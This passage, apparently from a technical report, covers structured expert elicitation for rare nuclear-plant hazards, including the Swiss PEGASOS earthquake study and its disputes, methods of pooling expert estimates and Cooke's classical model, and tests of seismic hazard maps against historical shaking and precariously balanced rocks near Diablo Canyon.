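10. Conduct a participatory peer review.

The review is last in the list, but to be participatory it has to accompany the other steps. Like Budnitz and colleagues, the guidance aims to capture the center, body and range of the technical community's views. It does not replace the SSHAC guidelines, which still apply to hazard studies. The main difference is that a SSHAC panel usually builds a whole model of earthquake sources or ground motion, whereas a panel under the 2024 guidance may estimate only a few quantities or rank the importance of several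 physical effects.

#### Framing the question

A poorly framed question can create uncertainty that none of the experts has. Suppose an expert is confident that a region has 0.1 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or larger per year, but thinks that the constant b in the Gutenberg-Richter relation could be from 0.9 to 1.1. The expert's estimate of the frequency of magnitude 6 or larger is then between 6e-4 and 1.6e-3 per year.

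An analyst might instead ask for the constants a and b separately. The expert would correctly give 2.6 to 3.4 for a and 0.9 to 1.1 for b. If the analyst then treats the two as independent, the low value of a can occur with the high value of b, and vice versa, so the frequency of magnitude 6 earthquakes runs from 1e-4 to 1e-2. This widens the range from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 100, although the expert's opinion is the same. Asking directly for the frequency of magnitude 6 earthquakes would have avoided the problem and given the expert a number to compare with the historical record.

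A question also has to be precise enough that every expert interprets it the same way. If the question is "How likely is a large earthquake near the plant?", each expert has to decide what counts as large and near, and some of their disagreement will come from using different definitions.

#### Overconfidence and anchoring

People asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value usually give one that is too narrow. A trainer can show experts this by asking them for 90% ranges on 20 quantities with known values. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true value, but often far fewer do. For rare events, this overconfidence lowers the mean of the estimated frequency distribution. If an expert's 95th percentile should be ten times the median but the expert sets it at only three times, the mean of a lognormal distribution is too low by a factor of about two, even though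 the median is right.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. An expert who has just read that an earlier study found 1e-5 per year is likely to adjust that figure instead of making a new estimate. A common precaution is to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate. The expert should also explain what would have to be true for the frequency to fall outside that range. Experts can write down their first answers privately, so that the most senior person's answer does not influence everyone else's. The 2024 guidance covers training against anchoring, along with social pressure and mental fatigue in workshops.

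#### Recording the reasons

The final record has to include the reasons for each judgement as well as the numbers. If an expert gave a model little weight because it rested on a small set of recordings, a later analyst who knows this can revise the weight when more recordings arrive. Without the reason, the analyst can only keep the number or start again. Large SSHAC studies also produce a hazard input document, which sets out the finished model in the form needed for the hazard calculation.

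### PEGASOS

In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, then called HSK, required the country's nuclear plants to update their earthquake hazard estimates and chose the SSHAC Level 4 process for the work. The plants' owners paid for the study, PEGASOS, and hired Nagra, the Swiss nuclear waste disposal organisation, to manage it. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004) reported the results after four years of work.

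The study covered the sites of Beznau, Gösgen, Leibstadt and Mühleberg. Four teams modelled the earthquake sources, five experts estimated ground motion on rock, and another group worked out how the soil at each site would change the shaking. Musson, Sellami and Brüstle describe one source team's work in *Preparing a seismic hazard model for Switzerland*. Each three-member team was expected to consider opinions in the wider scientific community as well as its own. The teams recorded their finished models in documents called elicitation summaries.

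PEGASOS held five rounds of workshops, with elicitation interviews between them. The experts discussed data needs, existing models, one another's first estimates, and the effect of those estimates on the hazard, in that order. The fifth workshop presented the results. HSK's review team followed the project as its participatory peer reviewer.

For the peak acceleration on rock with a mean annual exceedance frequency of 1e-4, the 85th percentile of that frequency was about 20 times the 15th. If the distribution was lognormal, the 15th percentile was about 8e-6 per year and the 85th about 1.6e-4. The same ratio at Yucca Mountain was 30.

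Most of this uncertainty came from the median ground-motion models. Small earthquakes in Switzerland produce weaker shaking than similar earthquakes elsewhere in Europe, and the experts could not tell whether the same was true of large ones. This matters because nearby earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 contribute most of the hazard from strong shaking.

Each expert's own range contributed more to the total uncertainty than the differences between experts did. Abrahamson and colleagues took this as a good sign because it suggested that each expert had considered other people's views.

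### The dispute over the results

The new hazard estimate was higher than those in earlier Swiss studies, and the plants' risk analysts had to use it. In a 2005 journal article, *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, argued that the estimate was too high, that the procedure inflated the uncertainty and that nobody had validated the results.

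On the first point, Abrahamson and colleagues had already answered that the older studies' estimates were too low because they had not properly accounted for the scatter in ground motion. When analysts added the scatter to the old calculations, they got results comparable to those of PEGASOS. In the earlier single-source example, shaking above 0.5 g would be impossible without the scatter.

The regulator, HSK, gave some support to the complaint about uncertainty. In its 2004 review, it judged that the overall range might be "somewhat too diffuse", mainly because separate groups had estimated rock motion and soil effects. Modelling the soil separately can double-count differences between sites that the ground-motion scatter already includes.

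Klügel had also compared PEGASOS with what he presented as validation exercises. Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that these were just other hazard calculations with different and often questionable assumptions. They are right that one model cannot validate another, because a difference between them does not show which is wrong. But their reply does not validate PEGASOS either, and 40 years of records from four sites are far too short to test a frequency of 1e-4 per year. Both sides also had a stake in the result. Klügel worked for a plant that would have to meet the new hazard, and the people who had led the study helped write the reply.

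Klügel later tested the results against known historical earthquakes. He recommended that future studies report the duration of strong shaking along with its strength, and that analysts compare a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) with calculations for specific earthquakes (Klügel 2016, *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA*).

### The refinement and its rejection

The owners decided to collect more data and reduce the uncertainty. Renault says in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* that they hoped to benefit especially from advances in ground-motion modelling. The PEGASOS Refinement Project began in September 2008, only four years after the original report, and delivered its report in December 2013. Two of the ground-motion experts resigned during the project, and one person replaced them.

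The new mean hazard was generally lower, while the medians were comparable in some cases. The regulator, now called ENSI, found that much of the fall came from the project's limited changes to the earthquake sources, although a successful reduction in uncertainty would also produce this pattern. The project had expected those changes to matter little and had put most of its effort into ground motion and soil (ENSI, 2015).

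The project had stopped consulting its source experts in 2011 and did not discover how much their changes affected the hazard until May 2013. It did not go back to them, so they could not reconsider their judgements in light of the results. SSHAC studies hold feedback workshops to give experts that chance.

ENSI accepted the ground-motion and soil models but rejected the source model, and therefore the hazard results. It also observed that the ground-motion and soil experts had mostly held to proponent positions and seemed unsure how to represent the community's view, the difficulty the National Research Council panel had foreseen. When ENSI asked the project to check its calculations with independent software, the project declined, saying this was not standard practice. ENSI replied that analysts in the United States had done it since the 1980s.

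The owners' association, swissnuclear (2015), responded that a participatory reviewer's job is to follow the work as it happens. ENSI had raised the treatment of maximum magnitudes and earthquake rates in written comments from 2008 onwards, but it examined the source model closely only at the end, when it saw how much the hazard had fallen. ENSI was also both the participatory reviewer and the regulator that decided whether to accept the study, so the project had no separate panel to tell it earlier that the source work was inadequate.

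ENSI then issued its own "hybrid model" of the hazard and gave the plants until mid-2019 to submit new PSAs, 20 years after HSK had first asked for an updated hazard estimate.

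## Combining the experts' numbers

The analyst has to combine the panel's estimates into one for the PSA. Suppose three experts put the frequency of a damaging flood at 1e-4, 1e-6 and 1e-8 per year. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 3.4e-5. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 1e-6. The harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, is 3e-8. An analyst who drops hazards below 1e-7 per year would drop this flood if they used the harmonic mean but keep it if they used either of the others.

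The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three experts has the right model and the analyst has no idea which. The probability of a flood next year is then the average of the three estimates, and 99% of it comes from the expert who said 1e-4. The geometric mean is better if the estimates are independent measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because the errors then tend to cancel. Estimates of rare hazards seldom meet these conditions, because experts share the same data and usually disagree about which model is right.

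The arithmetic mean is more sensitive than the geometric mean to unusually high estimates, and less sensitive to unusually low ones. If a fourth expert estimates 1e-2, the arithmetic mean rises 75-fold to 2.5e-3, while the geometric mean rises only to 1e-5. If the fourth expert estimates 1e-12, the arithmetic mean falls slightly to 2.5e-5, but the geometric mean falls to 3.2e-8.

### Pooling distributions and averaging percentiles

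Experts usually give a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose expert A's median is 1e-6 per year and expert B's is 1e-4, and each distribution is lognormal with its 5th and 95th percentiles a factor of ten below and above the median. In linear pooling, the analyst averages the probabilities that the experts give to each range of frequencies, which produces a mixture of the two distributions. Alternatively, the analyst can separately average the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles, using either the frequencies or their logarithms.

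| Per year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1e-7 | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 2.7e-6 |
| Expert B | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-3 | 2.7e-4 |
| Mixture | 1.7e-7 | 1e-5 | 6.0e-4 | 1.3e-4 |
| Averaged percentiles | 5.1e-6 | 5.1e-5 | 5.1e-4 | 1.3e-4 |
| Averaged logarithms of percentiles | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 2.7e-5 |

The mixture treats the experts' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, so its range is much wider than either expert's. Both kinds of averaging give a range as narrow as one expert's, although the experts' medians differ by a factor of 100. Averaging the logarithms also lowers the mean from above 1e-4 to well below it.

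Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". In their example, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, so the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report a test on 33 studies in which the analysts knew the answers to some of the questions. In 18 of the studies, a statistical test of how well the averaged percentiles fitted those answers rejected them at the 5% level.

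Geometric pooling multiplies the experts' probability densities and rescales the result. In the example it gives the same distribution as averaging the logarithms. Its supporters value the fact that, unlike a mixture, it gives the same answer whether new data are taken into account before or after pooling. But it puts most of the probability where the experts' distributions overlap, and it assigns zero to any frequency that even one expert considers impossible.

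### Agreement through discussion

A panel can also discuss the estimate until its members accept one distribution. This assumes that the better arguments will persuade the panel. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that group discussion can suffer from group biases, halo effects and dominating personalities. The final distribution may also hide the fact that some members still disagree.

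Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, proposed rational consensus, in which the experts and the analyst agree beforehand on a method for combining the answers and then accept whatever result it gives. Cooke requires that anyone be able to check the method, and that it test the experts against data, encourage them to state their true opinions, and treat them all fairly before their results are in.

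### Cooke's classical model

Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. The name refers to classical statistics, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity the study needs and for a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know.

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the study's own subject whose answers will appear shortly after the panel meets, such as figures in a forthcoming official report. They treat questions from a related field with answers that already exist as a last resort. Many studies use about ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

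The analyst first scores each expert's statistical accuracy. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If pₖ is the expected share for interval k and sₖ is the actual share among M seed questions, the analyst calculates

r = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

If an expert's percentiles are right, r approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that such an expert would get an r at least this large by chance. A score near zero means that the expert's stated ranges do not fit the facts.

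An expert could score well on accuracy alone by giving very wide ranges, so there is also an information score:

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / uₖ)

Here uₖ is the fraction of the whole range that the expert's interval k covers. The whole range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and the analyst usually extends it by 10% at each end. Hanea and Nane advise a logarithmic scale for answers that span more than about four orders of magnitude. Experts who give narrow intervals get high information scores.

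An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy × information, but is zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. The cutoff discourages gaming because, with it, experts do best in the long run only by giving their true opinions. Cooke (2022) says in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that the theory does not fix the cutoff's value. Some analysts set it at 0.05 or 0.01, and others set it low enough to include everyone. A third option is to choose the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions, which typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

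### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose experts A and B from the earlier table answer ten seed questions, each about a percentage between 0 and 100. Expert A gives ranges like 30 to 70, and the true value falls below the range on one question and above it on another. Expert B gives ranges like 40 to 60, and the true value falls below the range on three questions and above it on three others.

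| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| r | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.46 | 0.0021 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99.5% | 0.5% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's and score about twice as high on information, but B's accuracy score is more than 400 times lower, so B gets only 0.5% of the weight. The mixture's mean flood frequency is 3.9e-6 per year with these weights and 1.3e-4 with equal weights. B still supplies 31% of the 3.9e-6. A cutoff of 0.05 on the accuracy score removes B and lowers the mean to 2.7e-6. If A and B had exchanged seed answers, the mean would have been 2.7e-4.

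Small changes in the seed answers can greatly change the combined mean. If B had missed four answers instead of six, two above B's ranges and two below, B's accuracy score would be 0.10 and B's weight 20%. The mean would then be 5.6e-5, about 20 times higher than with B excluded. B would pass the cutoff even though an expert with correct 90% ranges would miss four or more of ten answers only about 1% of the time. Cooke says that ten seed questions can identify only gross differences between experts.

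Hanea and Nane show that a high score is not always better than a moderate one. Two of their imaginary experts gave the same ranges on ten questions and missed the same two answers. One of them also gave four medians that were exactly right, yet scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83, because the method counts an answer equal to the median as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane therefore advise analysts not to read much into differences between scores above 0.05.

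Low scores are common. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. Combining experts helps, and only 6.7% of 222 combined distributions from 74 studies scored below 0.05. A third of these distributions weighted the experts equally.

### The evidence for performance weights

Colson and Cooke examined 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. They scored each set of weights on the seed questions by accuracy × information, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one study. With one set of weights per study, the performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted score. By 2022 Cooke had 58 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 53 of them.

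These comparisons favour performance weights, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. In a fairer test, analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and check them on the rest. The first such tests left out one question at a time and gave mixed results. Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies, then no significant difference in a larger set of 40.

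Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80% by four to one. The weighted prediction for the missing tail is then 32% instead of 50%. Leaving out a head favours the other expert by the same ratio, so the prediction for the missing head is also 32%.

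Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible division (45 divisions if there are ten questions). Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on accuracy × information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They were about 75% as statistically accurate as equal weights but about twice as informative. When Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on 49 studies, performance weights scored higher in 42, although their average accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

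The result therefore depends on accepting less accuracy in exchange for narrower ranges. The loss is small for this score, which often differs between experts by factors of thousands. However, a test on two questions has little power to detect overconfidence. A narrow range is also an advantage only if it contains the true value, and in a safety study missing a high value is usually the more serious error. The validation studies also measure success by the same product that determines the weights, and Cooke is an author of most of them. One test with a different measure also favors performance weighting. Eggstaff and colleagues found in an older set of studies that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted one in 74% of predictions.

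Five of the 33 studies concerned geological hazards, the closest match to nuclear hazard work.

| Subject | Experts | Seed questions | Score of performance weights ÷ score of equal weights, on questions not used to set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic hazards, Tristan da Cunha | 18 | 17 | 2.57 |
| Seismic hazard model, Canterbury, New Zealand | 12 | 14 | 1.50 |
| Tectonic hazards for siting radioactive waste, Japan | 21 | 16 | 1.18 |
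| Fissure eruptions, Iceland | 14 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, Italy | 14 | 16 | 0.84 |

Performance weights did better in three of the five, but five is too few to show whether they work better or worse for hazards than for other subjects.

### Whether skill lasts and carries over

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are really better than others at judging uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences in score are luck. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts. If the differences were luck, only about 2.5 of the real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

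This is good evidence that skill persists from one seed question to the next within a session. By the same calculation, luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test does not show that skill on the seed questions carries over to the quantities the study is about, whose true values usually stay unknown.

In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) compared performance weights based on relevant seed questions with weights based on questions from outside the experts' field, and found no appreciable difference between them. Both sets of weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on statistical accuracy. The experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different subjects. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who cannot find relevant seed questions to use equal weights.

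If irrelevant seed questions produce weights as good as those from relevant ones, seed questions may mainly measure an expert's general tendency to give ranges that are too narrow or too wide. Relevant questions would then be less important, but a high score would also be weak evidence that an expert understands earthquakes or pipes.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had all the weight in some cases and none in others. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, De Nooy (2025) found that across 49 studies, removing one expert or one question changed the accuracy scores of the optimised combinations less than those of equal weights. The two findings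 are compatible because a combination can keep a similar score even when the weight shifts to a different expert.

### Why nuclear studies rarely use performance weights

Most nuclear panels weight the experts equally or, as in the SSHAC process, let the people who integrate the judgements set the weights. The NRC's 2024 general guidance leaves advice on weighting the experts to future work.

Equal weights suit these panels because the panels are meant to represent the full range of defensible views, and the classical model often gives all the weight to one or two people. An expert who draws a map of earthquake sources or weights a logic tree also hasn't given percentiles for a quantity, so the analyst would have to score the expert on a different task. Hanea and Nane say there is no reason to assume that skill at one task transfers to another. A regulator may also find it easier to defend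 a panel in which every qualified expert counts than one that gives most of them no weight because of their answers to ten questions.

Supporters of performance weights reply that equal weighting is not neutral. If four of the five panel members trained in the same school of thought, that school gets 80% of the weight, so the choice of panel in effect determines the answer. Equal weighting also gives full influence to experts whose ranges have just proved badly wrong. Cooke answers the complaint about excluded experts by saying that another expert with weight has usually already covered their views, and that the study still records their reasons. He and his colleagues attribute the method's slow spread to the effort of finding good seed questions and a shortage of analysts who can explain the mathematics.

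In the 1990s, the European Union and the NRC used performance scoring in a well-known group of joint studies that estimated the uncertainty in the consequences of reactor accidents. The panel on how radioactive material spreads through the air had 23 seed questions. The method suits this subject because researchers can release a harmless tracer gas and measure where it goes. They cannot get similar measurements for a magnitude 7 earthquake under a plant, because they cannot produce one and it is too rare to wait for.

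### Seed questions for events at 1e-6 per year

An analyst cannot use an event with a frequency of 1e-6 per reactor-year as a seed question, because it is very unlikely to happen in time to score the answers. Seed questions have to be about something more common, such as the number of small leaks in a fleet last year or the strongest shaking in a new set of recordings. Unpublished results from a search for ancient flood deposits would come closer, since they cover thousands of years, but would only test judgements about frequencies of 1e-3 or 1e-4.

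Seed questions can still reveal whether an expert tends to give ranges that are too narrow. An expert who does this for the rate of small leaks may well do the same for large pipe breaks. Seed questions cannot show whether the expert's central estimate for large breaks is right, because the expert can learn the rate of small leaks from a record that contains no large breaks.

The method is also weakest in the upper tail, where much of the risk lies. If an expert's distribution is lognormal and the 95th percentile is ten times the median, 40% of the mean comes from frequencies above the 95th percentile. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert would have an average of only 0.5 answers above the stated 95th percentiles. If those percentiles are really 85th percentiles, there is still a 20% chance that none of the ten answers will exceed them.

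Seed questions also cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share. At Yucca Mountain, questions about ordinary earthquakes would not have exposed the problem of unlimited scatter, and no set of weights on the experts would have removed it.

For events this rare, it seems reasonable to use seed questions to identify grossly overconfident experts, and to calculate the frequency with both equal and performance weights. If the two results differ by a factor of ten, a PSA that reports only one understates how uncertain the frequency is.

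## Checking hazard estimates against later events

Analysts use seed questions to score experts, but the scores don't test the hazard estimates built from the experts' answers. Analysts can test an estimate by comparing it with later events, or with older events not used to make it. For frequencies of 1e-4 per year and below, there are seldom enough events for the comparison to show much.

### How much evidence a test needs

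Building codes often rely on maps of the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 475 years. If an earthquake shakes a town harder than the mapped value, the map may still be right, because this should happen to about one town in ten every 50 years. Iervolino (2013), in *Probabilities and Fallacies*, argues that individual earthquakes cannot validate a hazard map.

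Counting exceedances across many sites gives better evidence than the record from a single site. If 100 independent sites each have a 10% chance of an exceedance, about ten exceedances are likely, and the chance of 20 or more is only about 0.2%. But one large earthquake can shake many sites at once. If the 100 sites form ten groups of ten, and all the sites in a group have exceedances together, the chance of 20 or more rises to 26%, because only two groups need to be affected. Iervolino, Giorgio and Cito (2017), in *The effect of spatial dependence on hazard validation*, revisited an Italian test and showed that allowing for this dependence can change its result.

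Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, measured how inaccurate a correct hazard map can appear. They made a hazard map for an imaginary region and simulated 10,000 histories of shaking from the same assumptions. After 50 years, shaking had exceeded the level on the 500-year map at an average of 10% of sites, as expected. In a region as quiet as northwest Europe, however, the share in a single history ranged from almost 0 to 90%. A 50-year test there could fail to detect that a map understated the shaking by 93% or overstated it by 200%. In a region 100 times more active, the test could still miss understatements of up to about 20% and overstatements of up to about 30%.

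Hazard estimates are harder to check this way for nuclear plants. If 60 sites each have a 1e-4 yearly frequency of shaking beyond some level, 40 years of operation give 2,400 site-years and 0.24 expected exceedances. The chance of seeing none is 79%. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the chance would still be 9%, and if it were ten times lower, 98%. A record with no exceedances is therefore weak evidence against a serious underestimate and almost no evidence against an overestimate.

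### The dispute over hazard maps

The magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan in March 2011 started a public argument about whether hazard maps work. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, report that Japan's 2010 map gave damaging shaking in the region less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years, or about once in 30,000 years, yet it happened within two years. The mapmakers had assumed that segments of the offshore trench would not break together, and expected an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi. Five segments broke together, releasing about 150 times as much energy as the expected earthquake.

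The assumption was based on a 1980 finding by seismologists that magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where young sea floor was sinking quickly beneath another plate, which was not the case off northeastern Japan. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake contradicted this pattern, which then disappeared with better data. Stein and colleagues conclude that the pattern came from a short record, because magnitude 9 earthquakes are so rare that most trenches had not had one since modern instruments came into use.

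Stein and colleagues also cite the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed more than 80,000 people. The fault that caused it had a low mapped hazard because it had produced few recent earthquakes, although satellite measurements showed 1 to 3 millimetres of movement across it each year, enough over several centuries for a large earthquake. The map for Haiti had a similar flaw before the 2010 earthquake there. Stein and colleagues accept that any one of these failures could be bad luck, but argue that there have been too many for bad luck to explain them all. They want mapmakers to test each map against simple alternatives, such as one that gives a whole region the same hazard.

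Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, criticized a 2011 opinion article by Stein, Geller and Liu. That article repeated Geller's view that the Japanese map and its methods "should be discarded", because deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places with relatively low mapped hazard. Hanks and colleagues objected that this argument confuses where earthquakes happen with how often the ground at a site shakes beyond a given level.

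Deadly earthquakes in low-hazard areas are also less surprising than they sound. If 80% of a country has a quarter of the earthquake rate per square kilometre of the rest, half of its earthquakes will occur in that 80%. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the examples after the earthquakes adds a further bias. Their more convincing evidence is that mapmakers left out data that were already available, such as ground movement in China and ancient tsunami deposits in Japan. These omissions were clearly mistakes, even without a count of exceedances.

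Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) wrote in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* that nobody had validated PSHA by objective testing in almost 50 years of use, and that its defenders seemed to count a study as successful if clients or regulators accepted it. They also conceded that no existing method gives reliable estimates of seismic hazard, so replacing PSHA would not by itself solve the problem.

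### Comparisons with centuries of shaking

The tests that critics wanted have since suggested the opposite error, that hazard models overpredict shaking. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, compared recent hazard models with historical reports of shaking. Researchers convert old descriptions, such as fallen chimneys or cracked walls, into a number on an intensity scale. If a map has a return period of T years and the record covers t years, the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level at least once should be about 1 − e^(−t/T).

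| Region | Return period of map (years) | Length of record (years) | Expected share of sites with an exceedance | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Chance is unlikely to explain five low results from separate countries. Salditch and colleagues looked for a common cause, mainly using the California data, which contain 46,502 observations from 62 earthquakes, according to the earthquake news site Temblor. Allowing for small earthquakes missing from the historical record reduced the gap by 10 to 15%. Using the median hazard instead of the mean reduced it by about 10%. Including the effects of local soil increased it by up to 10%.

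Most of the gap came from the equations that convert predicted acceleration or velocity into intensity. They work well for average shaking but overestimate intensity for the unusually strong shaking, for a given earthquake, that causes most of the hazard at long return periods. Correcting this in California closed 40 to 70% of the gap. If the correction applies equally to the 475-year map, the observed share rises from 6% to between 15% and 22%, still below the expected 29%.

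Salditch and colleagues find no evidence of a systematic problem with the hazard models. Stein, a coauthor who was a critic in 2012, says in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024) that there now seems to be "no fundamental problem" with the maps, although some may be poor where the earthquake history is short. The correction has been worked out in detail only for California, so the conclusion for the other four countries depends on the same bias existing there.

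Instrument records avoid the conversion problem. In *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023) counted exceedances at 143 Italian recording stations between 1973 and 2019. They simulated 500,000 earthquake histories for each model to find how many exceedances to expect if the model were correct. The simulations had each earthquake shake many stations at once and allowed for stations that were not working. The results for peak acceleration are below, with the range that contains about 95% of the simulated counts.

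| Return period (years) | 2004 Italian model: observed (range) | 2019 Italian model: observed (range) | 2020 European model: observed (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 (76–140) | 55 (75–165) | 48 (76–163) |
| 475 | 8 (4–19) | 4 (4–22) | 4 (5–21) |
| 2,475 | 2 (0–5) | 0 (0–6) | 0 (0–5) |

All three models predicted too many exceedances at the 50-year level. This may reflect missing recordings, or the way seismologists remove aftershocks from the earthquake catalogue before building a model. At 2,475 years, every model passed, but the acceptable range began at zero, so the test could not have detected overprediction. The stations collected roughly 6,000 station-years of data, so even this dense network would be expected to record only about 0.6 exceedances at the 1e-4 level that matters for nuclear plants. The test could hardly distinguish the three models, even though they differ by more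 than 35% at some sites.

### Plants shaken beyond their design values

Earthquakes have shaken several nuclear plants harder than their designers assumed. In August 2005, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Miyagi exceeded the design shaking at the Onagawa plant, though only at some frequencies of vibration. In July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Instruments at the base of Unit 1 recorded about 0.69 g, compared with a design value of 0.28 g. In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia produced about 0.26 g at North Anna, where the design value for structures on rock was 0.12 g. The operating reactors shut down safely in all three cases. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had a transformer fire and small releases of radioactive water, but its main safety systems worked.

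Engineers set all of these design values by choosing a large earthquake from known faults or the historical record and calculating its shaking, rather than by using a hazard curve. The exceedances therefore do not refute any PSHA, but they give a rough idea of how often shaking exceeds such values.

North Anna was a single exceedance among about 60 US sites. If the design values were exceeded with a frequency of 1e-4 per year, there would be a 21% chance of at least one exceedance in 2,400 site-years, so the event is unremarkable. The Jeffreys estimate of the frequency is 1.5/2,400, or 6e-4 per year, with a 90% range from 7e-5 to 1.6e-3.

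The Japanese record is harder to explain by luck. Japan has fewer than 20 plant sites, and even 20 sites would provide only 800 site-years over 40 years. At an exceedance frequency of 1e-4 per year, the chance of two or more exceedances from separate earthquakes in that time is 0.3%. Onagawa and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had theirs within two years of each other, and this count leaves out other Japanese exceedances in 2007 and 2011. Many of the older Japanese design values evidently had return periods closer to several hundred years than to 10,000.

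The plants' survival is evidence about their fragility, a separate part of the PSA. Designers add margins, and brief shaking from a moderate earthquake can have a high peak acceleration but do little damage. Yet if such shaking had a 20% chance of damaging a core, all three plants would avoid core damage about half the time, so their survival cannot show that the chance is as low as 1% or 2%.

### The balanced rocks near Diablo Canyon

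Fragile rocks can extend the test to thousands of years, as at Yucca Mountain. In 2020, Rood, Rood and colleagues, in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, applied the method near Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. They studied seven balanced rocks at Double Rock, about 6 kilometres from the offshore Hosgri Fault. The plant is a similar distance from the fault and on similar ground, so the rocks have been exposed to the same earthquake sources.

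The rocks stand on former sea stacks, pillars that waves carved before the land rose. Over time, blocks fell away and left the present shapes. To date those falls, Rood and colleagues took 31 samples from the surfaces around the seven rocks and measured their beryllium-10, which builds up in exposed rock like the chlorine-36 at Yucca Mountain. The ages ranged from 17,000 to 95,000 years. The researchers used the youngest cluster, six samples averaging 21,000 years, to estimate how long the rocks had been in their current fragile shape.

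The most fragile rock has a 50% chance of toppling at about 0.45 g. Rood and colleagues started with the plant's 2015 hazard model, from a Level 3 SSHAC study. They used a version that analysts had modified with more site-specific shaking models. They deleted every hazard curve in the logic tree that gave the rock less than a 5% chance of surviving 21,000 years, then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1.

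| Peak acceleration at 1e-4 per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g |
| Mean hazard curve | 1.02 g | 0.74 g |
| 95th percentile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g |

The mean fell by 27%. When Rood and colleagues varied the rock's age and fragility within their uncertainties, the reduction ranged from 8% to 51%, and fragility accounted for most of that range.

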